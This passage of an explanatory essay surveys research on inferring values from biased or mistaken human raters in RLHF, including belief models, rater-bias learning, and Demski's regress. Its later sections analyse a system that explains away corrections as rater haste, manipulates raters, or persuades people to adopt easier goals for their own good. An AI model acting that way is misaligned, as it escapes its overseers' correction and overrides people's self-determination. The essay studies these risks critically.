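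Suppose the rater then sees one more piece of valid code, notices a hole in it, and scores it −3. The weight for a hole must be −4. The learner can now go back to the first piece of code, which has a hole the rater missed, and change its value from 1 to −3. This is what Demski means by reinterpreting feedback, but it works only because the learner knows which hole the rater missed.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if any change in the weights that alters the true value of some possible behaviour also alters at least one of the rater's scores. They prove that a learner with a complete model can recover the true values exactly. In practice, the rater has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, and in varied enough combinations. If the rater notices security holes only in code that also has a syntax error, the learner may be able to infer how bad the two are together but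 not how bad each is.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. In another of their examples, a developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice, who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The developer can work out the weight she gives each feature from her scores for four suitably varied stories. Three scores are enough if the developer already knows that her weights for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite.

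These results assume that the learner receives exact numerical scores. With comparisons, the learner can recover scores only up to a constant, and the guarantee also requires the total amount of all features to be the same for every behaviour, and for every observation as the rater understands it.

### Covering an unknown belief model

Nobody has a list of all the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can substitute for the true one. They say that a substitute covers the true model if, for any values the rater might have, some choice of weights in the substitute reproduces both the true value of every behaviour and the rater's score for every observation. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, fitting it to the rater's scores recovers the true values, even though the learner never finds out how the rater thinks.

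Suppose the rater thinks only about "security holes", while the substitute has separate features for leaked passwords and missing access checks. The substitute covers the true model, because it can give both features the same weight. But it may no longer be complete, because if the rater notices leaked passwords but never missing access checks, the feedback doesn't determine the weight for the second feature. Adding features makes a substitute more likely to cover the true model, but also requires more feedback to determine the weights. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

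In one worked example, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid while a rater watches from one side. A substitute model that gives every arrangement its own value covers the rater's model but leaves some values undetermined. If the developer also requires rotated and mirrored arrangements to have the same value, the ambiguity disappears.

For practical use, they propose taking the features from a large language model. As it reads, the model produces long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, so the representation might contain everything the rater cares about. The learner would then proceed in three steps:

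1. It runs a version of the language model that shares the rater's blind spots on what the rater saw.
2. It finds the weights that best predict the rater's scores from the internal representation.
3. It applies the same weights to the representation that the unrestricted model produces when it reads the full record.

When the rater's only limitation is missing information, the same language model can do both jobs. In the installation example, it would be given only the log in the first two steps and the full record in the third. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model isn't shown the hidden error while it is trained on the rater's votes, so it can't learn to treat hidden errors as acceptable. It might then classify a hidden failure as a failure when given the full record.

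Hiding information does not help when raters see everything but misunderstand it. For those cases, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers while still internally representing the mistake that the person would miss. An earlier version may also miss quite different mistakes from those a human rater would miss.

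Lang and Forré prove the theorems about completeness and covering, but they report no experiments testing whether a language model can supply a belief model that meets the theorems' conditions. They suggest starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

A rater who sees everything that happened can still misjudge what will happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study raters' beliefs about the abilities of the system they are training. Regret, one of the two standards in the delivery game, compares a route with the best possible play. Dandekar and colleagues instead compare a route with the play the rater expects from this system.

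Suppose two raters watch the same two clips, one of a self-driving car starting to overtake a slow car and one of it staying behind. Both raters value overtaking safely at 1, failing at −1 and staying behind at 0. The first thinks the car succeeds 90% of the time, so overtaking has an expected value of 0.8 and, with β at 1, she prefers that clip 69% of the time. The second thinks it succeeds 30% of the time, so overtaking has an expected value of −0.4 and he prefers that clip 40% of the time.

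If the first rater is wrong about the car, their votes may train it to attempt manoeuvres it can't complete. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best system after training on a given set of pairs. They prove that one belief about an action's value that is wrong by δ reduces the trained system's expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 10δ. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation, which neural networks don't do.

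They then simulated a system that crosses a grid with cliffs and makes a random move some of the time. A simulated rater judged its routes while assuming a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average reward after training, with the result for correct beliefs in bold:

| Rate the rater assumes | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
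|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an actual rate of 10%, where assuming perfect play worked better. Larger mistakes about the rate also didn't always do more harm. When the actual rate was 50%, assuming 10% was worse than assuming 0%. The experiment supports the claim that assuming perfect play can hurt results when the system is unreliable, but not a general rule that beliefs closer to the truth give better results.

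To test whether such beliefs affect real people's votes, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster, which would be riskier if it made a mistake. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each.

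People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell from the study which video changed people's votes.

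The researchers counted only answers given with extremely high confidence, to remove careless responses, and they expect a less strict analysis to strengthen the result. But the videos could have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences, so the filter may have kept different kinds of answers in each group. The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general, though participants' written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car in particular. GPT-4 scored the comments about the car's skills as less favourable when they came from people who had seen the crash.

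### Correcting beliefs before the rating

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training proceeds. The examples must be representative, because a developer who showed only successes could use the same method to manipulate the votes. They don't propose inferring each rater's beliefs and correcting for them afterwards. Their study shows that a video can shift votes, but they did not train a system on those votes to see whether it performed better.

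*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, applies the same idea to the consequences of advice. Raters see a simulated future outcome before they judge an answer. For example, a user asked to rate praise for their business plan would first see how the business might fare. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, *RLHS* reports that systems trained this way were significantly more useful than those trained with standard RLHF on immediate feedback, while users remained highly satisfied. It also reports some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

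Raters who see a simulated outcome no longer have to predict it, but their judgement depends on the simulation. A single simulated outcome may be lucky or unlucky, which only adds noise, but a simulator that consistently produces overly good outcomes would bias every rater's judgement. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, where the effects of advice depend on what people do next.

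Correcting a rater's belief has a clear advantage over modelling it, because correction produces new information. In the installation example, a rater who sees the suppressed error judges the hidden failure directly and gives it −2, so the learner needs neither the 80% figure nor the equation. Modelling can only reinterpret existing votes, some of which fit several sets of values equally well.

Both approaches also need someone to know what happened. A learner can't reinterpret approval of a clean log unless it can tell which clean logs omit a failure, and a developer who can tell that could usually show the rater the failure. Modelling the rater is therefore most useful when the votes already exist, when checking every case would take too long, or when raters wouldn't understand the full record even if they saw it.

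Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements of full records, which take more work, with easier judgements of partial ones. Suppose raters judge a small sample of installations twice, first from the log and then from the full record. With the full record, they value a success at 3 and a hidden failure at −2. With only the log, they value a clean one at 2, which implies that they assumed an 80% chance of success. The learner can use that figure to interpret the remaining votes on logs alone, but the developer would need to repeat the sample as training changes the system and raters change their minds about it.

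## Can a system learn what raters mean without being told how they err?

All the corrections so far rely on outside knowledge about raters. Setting the length term requires pairs of equally good answers, detecting cognitive biases requires labelled examples, and using a belief rule requires an estimate of what raters thought had happened. A more ambitious learner would assume nothing about how raters err and infer both their errors and their values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour isn't enough to determine both, even for a learner that can predict everything a person would ever do.

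### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R represents what the person values. The planner p is the procedure that turns those values into actions, with all its biases, so it does the job of a rater model. Together they produce a policy π, which lists what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The learner knows π and has to find p and R. Suppose a rater always picks the more polite of two answers. At least three explanations fit:

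| Explanation | Value of a polite answer | Value of a rude answer | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "pick the polite one" |

All three explanations predict the same choice in every pair, so no vote is evidence for one over another. But a system that served the rater's values would be polite if the first were true, rude if the second were true, and have no reason to be either if the third were true.

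The same construction works for any behaviour. We get the rational explanation by giving a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. We get the perverse one by reversing the sign of every value and having the person choose the lowest. We get the indifferent one by setting every value to zero and putting the whole policy into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, because a planner can ignore the values and always return the person's policy, which makes any set of values compatible with any behaviour.

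Milder versions of this problem have already come up. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities if β and the reward difference both change sign. A rater with a β of 1 who values A more than B by 1 picks A 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a β of −1 who values A less than B by 1. Developers avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive. Similarly, the Dawid-Skene method must assume that raters are right more often than wrong. Developers also can't tell from votes alone how much of a preference for long answers belongs in the reward and how much in the length term, and the indifferent explanation puts all of it in the length term.

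More observation can't help, because the learner in this argument already knows π completely. Asking raters what they value doesn't help either, because the answer "I value politeness" is one more action in π, and a perverse planner can produce it too. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how much harm this ignorance could do. Whatever the system does, under some set of values it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

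### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue in four steps:

1. Applying p to R is a simple operation, so a program for any pair that fits the behaviour is nearly a program for the policy. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
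2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, the lines would be "the value is 1 if the policy picks this action and 0 otherwise" and "choose the highest value".
3. All three explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
4. A realistic account of the person's values and biases contains much more information, so it is more complex.

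They prove the first three steps for any reasonable programming language, but only argue for the fourth. In one experiment they use as an example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to separate biases from values, and people disagree about which is which. For instance, they disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory.

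Even if the fourth step is wrong, simplicity can't select the right explanation. If we reverse all the values in a realistic pair of planner and values, and make the planner act on the opposite of the values it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. Someone could design a programming language in which the right pair is a single character, but they would have to know the right pair first.

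Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count running time, the indifferent explanation still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the values to be about equally complex rules out the three extremes, but it doesn't rule out an explanation that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

People nevertheless often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, that they didn't learn from observation alone. They treat their result as a reason to look for a small set of such assumptions. The result doesn't count against ordinary reward learning as such, because the Bradley-Terry model with a positive β already contains a strong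 normative assumption.

### Learning biases from known values

One possible assumption concerns what goes on inside a person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He is betting very confidently, but she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, as people would in practice, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out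 that people already bring many normative assumptions to such observations.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions that are easier for a learner to use. They begin with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for random errors can't determine whether the student wanted to finish earlier or even later. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as overvaluing immediate pleasure, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

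Shah and colleagues' learner assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This prevents it from attributing a different bias to the person in each situation, but doesn't rule out that the person consistently does the opposite of what they want. They therefore also assume either that the learner knows what the person wants in some situations or that the person's behaviour is close to the best possible.

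In their experiments, simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A move did not always take a demonstrator where it intended to go. Of the six demonstrators, one planned perfectly, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one was underconfident, and two discounted the future in a way that made nearby rewards tempting. Each also had a version that made random errors.

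The learner used a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning. With one method, it studied 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. With the other, it began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted both the network and the inferred rewards to fit 8,000 grids with unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaging their results over each group of six demonstrators gives:

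| What the learner did | Demonstrators without random errors | Demonstrators with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed random errors only | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 84–87% | 86% |
| Assumed perfect planning, exact calculation | 96% | 48% |

Learning from known rewards did at least as well as either fixed assumption in both groups. Much of its advantage came from detecting whether the demonstrator made random errors. Among the six demonstrators who made none, it only matched the assumption of perfect planning, although five of them had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning works there because most demonstrators still end up at the best square. Learning helped most with the two noisy demonstrators who were tempted by nearby rewards. It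 scored over 98% with each, while assuming only random errors scored 77% and 75%.

In the last row, an exact calculation replaces the neural network. Without random errors, it beat the learned planner by 9 points, even though it modelled none of the biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, and they expected better networks to narrow the gap. Their conclusion fits the first column, but in the second the exact calculation collected only about half as much reward as the learned planner.

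The second method needed to start from perfect planning. Without that, the inferred rewards were worthless, yielding about 3% of the maximum in one version and slightly below zero in another. Yet the version that scored 3% predicted the perfect planner's moves in new grids 72% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%. It also scored the same 3% for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards barely moved from their starting values and the network explained the behaviour by itself. This is very close to the indifferent explanation, a rule with no values behind it. A learner can therefore predict people better than its rivals while understanding what they want much less well.

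When the demonstrators are raters, questions with verified answers can replace grids with known rewards. A developer could set the length term from raters' choices between equally correct answers. Using the same value for questions about tone assumes that raters overrate length by the same amount there. If they overrate it less, the correction will penalise useful detail. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of shared biases strong because people probably use different mental shortcuts for different tasks.

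Horter and colleagues corrected their judge with labelled examples, which also provide information that behaviour alone can't. Lang and Forré's 2025 theorems and Ng and colleagues' 2025 proof likewise rely on additional assumptions.

### How much does a wrong rater model matter?

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour does, as long as the learner knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) demonstrate this in *Human irrationality* with a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic and has one of four sets of preferences. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever set they have. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake, so the learner can infer that preference. On average (geometric mean), the learner gave the true preferences a probability of 25%, the same as guessing, when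 the driver planned seven steps ahead, 44% with five steps and 50% with three.

A teacher with a lower β can be more informative for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues tested several biases at different strengths in small random problems. With enough data, every bias except a form of loss aversion was more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths. Many other strengths made inference harder, so this doesn't mean biases usually help.

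When a learner assumed that systematically biased people made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the two rewards are worth nearly the same. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was much better than assuming random errors.

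Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because they couldn't have checked their inferences about real people's values. They would have had to judge those values from what people did or said, using their own assumptions about people's biases.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in such a model can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions drawn from a continuous range, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose values are very different from those it infers. They consider this case unlikely in practice because it requires the person to have odd habits at precisely the actions in the dataset.

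Their second theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones when both use the true reward. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match. c measures how sharply the fit to the choices worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. The theorem applies only if c is above zero, which rules out some unusual ways choices can depend on rewards.

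With the length bias, for example, raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a model without the bias predicts 50%, so D is 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, c is the smallest value of P × (1 − P) over the rewards under consideration, where P is the chance of choosing the longer answer. Here c is about 0.21, so the formula allows an error of up to 0.43, and the actual error is 0.405. If raters were nearly unanimous, with P at 99%, c would be about 0.01 and the same D would allow an error of 2. A small mistake about raters matters more when their choices give little information about the size of a difference in reward.

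Hong and colleagues tested the theorem with simulated biases and then with a model of human players. They trained this model to imitate ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. Its estimates improved as the researchers changed the player model it assumed from a nearly perfect player towards the imitation. This result supports work on better rater models, but the learner had only one number to infer.

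The theorem doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine the reward if the learner had the right model. A developer also can't use the theorem to check a rater model, because D depends on the true reward. A good fit to the votes doesn't show that D is small. In the length example, the model without the bias fits the votes perfectly by raising the longer answer's score by 0.405.

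### Demski's regress

If votes can't be used to find what is wrong with a rater model, people might be able to correct it directly, but their corrections are also feedback and may be wrong. A developer who tells the system that its raters overrate length may be treating a reasonable preference for detail as a bias. A second developer could comment on the first one's judgement, but that comment might also be wrong.

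Demski describes a regress in *Learning Normativity*. People can't write down their values precisely, so they have the system learn them. But they can also make mistakes in specifying how it should learn, and having it learn how to learn moves the problem up another level. He thinks each step gains something. Since nobody can give feedback on endlessly many levels, he wants what the system learns at one level to carry over to the others. This matters because, according to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, learning at the lower levels becomes almost impossible if the higher ones stay highly uncertain. A preference for simple explanations could apply at nearly every level, but Demski accepts that it isn't enough.

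Jérémy raised two doubts about this in his review. The first is that something still has to tell the system when it is applying a general lesson badly. The second is that the plan assumes the higher levels don't keep producing more and more important information.

Demski sketched a system built from quantilizers to show that his requirements weren't impossible to meet. A quantilizer starts with a source of outputs that people consider fairly safe, such as imitations of human answers. It scores these outputs and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. If one in 10,000 outputs from the source would be catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most one in 1,000, however wrong the scores are. A system that always picks the highest-scoring output doesn't have this protection.

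In the recursive version, the quantilizer picks packages that each contain a answer, a method for scoring outputs, a safe source and a share to pick from. The system draws three packages at random and uses the scoring method from the first, the source from the second and the share from the third to pick a new package. It repeats this until the mix of packages stops changing. People can give feedback on answers, on scoring methods, or on ways of judging scoring methods, and each piece of feedback changes the system's beliefs about the mix it should have started with.

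Demski judged that this design fails on reinterpretation. The system can learn better ways to interpret feedback, but it doesn't apply them to the feedback it already has. Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the system's beliefs about packages, and that rule stays fixed. Suppose a rater calls an answer "weird" and the system lowers its confidence in the packages that produced it. If the system later learns that this rater says "weird" about anything unusual, it still doesn't reverse the earlier change.

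He also worried about harmful packages in the starting mix. They could select innocent-looking successors that introduce subtle faults, and then disappear, leaving people with nothing to correct. In a reply to a comment on *Four Motivations*, Demski mentions another difficulty with a system whose hypotheses judge one another. The system's confidence in a hypothesis may depend on that same hypothesis, and evidence against one hypothesis may change the system's confidence in others that the first had endorsed. He doesn't know how such a system should update its beliefs, and suspects it would have to break Bayes' rule.

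### Treating feedback as a message

A reader of *Learning Normativity* proposed a different starting point, which he called a communication prior. The system assumes that someone is trying to tell it something, and infers what they mean from their choice of this message over the others they could have sent. His example comes from Codenames, a game in which players give one-word hints. "Blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so "sky" and "sapphire" is the better guess.

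The same reasoning helps with an ambiguous rating. Suppose a rater can say "bad", which has one meaning, or "weird", which could equally mean "bad" or "unusual", and that raters choose words in proportion to how clearly they convey the intended meaning. A rater who means "bad" will then say "bad" two thirds of the time and "weird" one third of the time, while a rater who means "unusual" will always say "weird". If the two meanings were equally likely beforehand, a rater who says "weird" is 75% likely to mean "unusual". This would rise to 100% with an ideal communicator, who would always choose the clearest word. People are less careful, so the proposal replaces the ideal communicator with a rough model of a person.

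In an ambitious extension of this idea, the system could treat its own source code as a message, since programmers wrote the code hoping it would lead to good estimates of human values. If the code contained a mistake, the system might recognise what the programmers had meant and act on that.

Demski agreed that a system has to understand feedback as an attempt to communicate, and said that his own design lacked this entirely. But he objected that the proposal builds in one particular model of communication, which the system can never move beyond. He would rather work out how a system could learn at every level and teach it about communication afterwards. The source-code idea might remove the limitation, but he thought it would be very difficult to make work. The proposer largely agreed, writing that his strategy relies on the system moving beyond its first model of communication and that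 "we have essentially no theory to back that up".

A communication model also leaves out errors that come from mistaken beliefs or carelessness rather than poor expression. The raters who thought the robot hand was holding the ball meant to approve of grasping and said so clearly. To interpret their approval, the system needs a model of what they saw and believed. Other raters may not be trying to communicate at all. If someone clicks quickly to finish a paid task, a system that treats each click as a deliberate message will infer an intention the rater didn't have.

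### Explaining away corrections

A system that can reinterpret feedback can also reinterpret corrections of its own behaviour. Suppose a system has learned to write long answers, and raters start marking them down. The long answers may be worse than it thought, or the raters may have become hurried and stopped reading to the end. If both explanations predict that 70% of votes will go to the shorter answer, the votes don't change their relative probability, so even after a thousand corrections the system is as confident as before that its answers are good.

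This can happen whenever the rater model is flexible enough to attribute the votes to haste, even if the system has no motive. Other evidence could help, such as reading times or votes from people with plenty of time. But a sufficiently flexible model can fit that evidence too, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result again.

As Demski argued, a system that follows the opposite policy and defines raters' values as whatever they approve of has no reason to avoid manipulating the raters. He wants the system to be able to conclude that feedback is corrupt, and accepts that the same ability allows what he calls malign reinterpretations. He hopes that a system that starts with simple but trustworthy interpretations will use them to reach better ones, though he offers no proof that a good start would be enough. If the initial interpretations are bad, the system could use them to dismiss the feedback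 that would have corrected it.

Demski would let people comment on the system's reasoning as well as its outputs. They could object that the system discounted a vote only because it was inconvenient, even if they couldn't say which answer was better. Demski says people couldn't give the necessary feedback without powerful tools for seeing how the system reached its interpretation. The system would also have to interpret their objections, as it does other feedback.

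### Overruling people for their own good

The system may also treat a person's real preferences as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a system that is trying to serve someone could end up taking control of them. Suppose it is 99% sure of a person's goals. It gives the remaining 1% to the idea that if it persuades them to pursue some easy goal, that goal becomes what they truly value. Left alone, the person achieves 10 units of value on either view. Persuaded, they achieve 500 on the unlikely view and 6 on the likely one:

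0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.9

A system that maximises the average will therefore persuade them, even though it is 99% sure this will leave them worse off. If the person makes mistakes, the calculation favours intervention even without the easy goal, because the system could make them pursue their own goals more effectively. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't represent the mental integrity and self-determination the person would lose.

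The paternalism Horter and colleagues acknowledge in their own method is much milder, because their system only gives some votes less weight and never controls anyone. They assume that a bias can hide people's true preferences, and they aim to learn what a person would have said without that bias. They also cite research in which people, in some circumstances, wanted machines to act on the intention behind a request instead of its literal wording.

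Horter and colleagues' medical example makes a good case for correcting for raters' errors. A doctor sees asthma in a patient's notes and fixes on it, although the chest pain comes from heart failure. A system trained to follow this judgement will learn to make a dangerous mistake, and the doctor would surely want it to learn the right diagnosis. But Horter and colleagues also list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to equal gains among the biases that may distort their votes. We can't tell from votes whether a patient who would give up a large benefit to avoid an equally large harm is making an error or simply cares more about avoiding harm and would still do so after long reflection.

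The case for letting a system revise its rater model is strongest when evidence from outside that model, such as a test result or a verified answer, can show that the rater was wrong. A system that can't revise its rater model still interprets every vote through it, and if the model misreads a rater's bias, more data won't correct the error. But where no outside check exists, as with tone or attitudes to risk, a system that can revise freely can replace people's preferences with a model of what they should want, and may still predict their votes just as well.

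A system could show a rater its interpretation of their feedback and ask whether it is right. A rater who learns that a long answer contained errors might agree that choosing it was a mistake, or explain that the detail was useful anyway. This would catch some misreadings, but a rater's agreement is weak evidence that the interpretation is right if the system is persuasive. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to the Allais paradox in 1974, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational.
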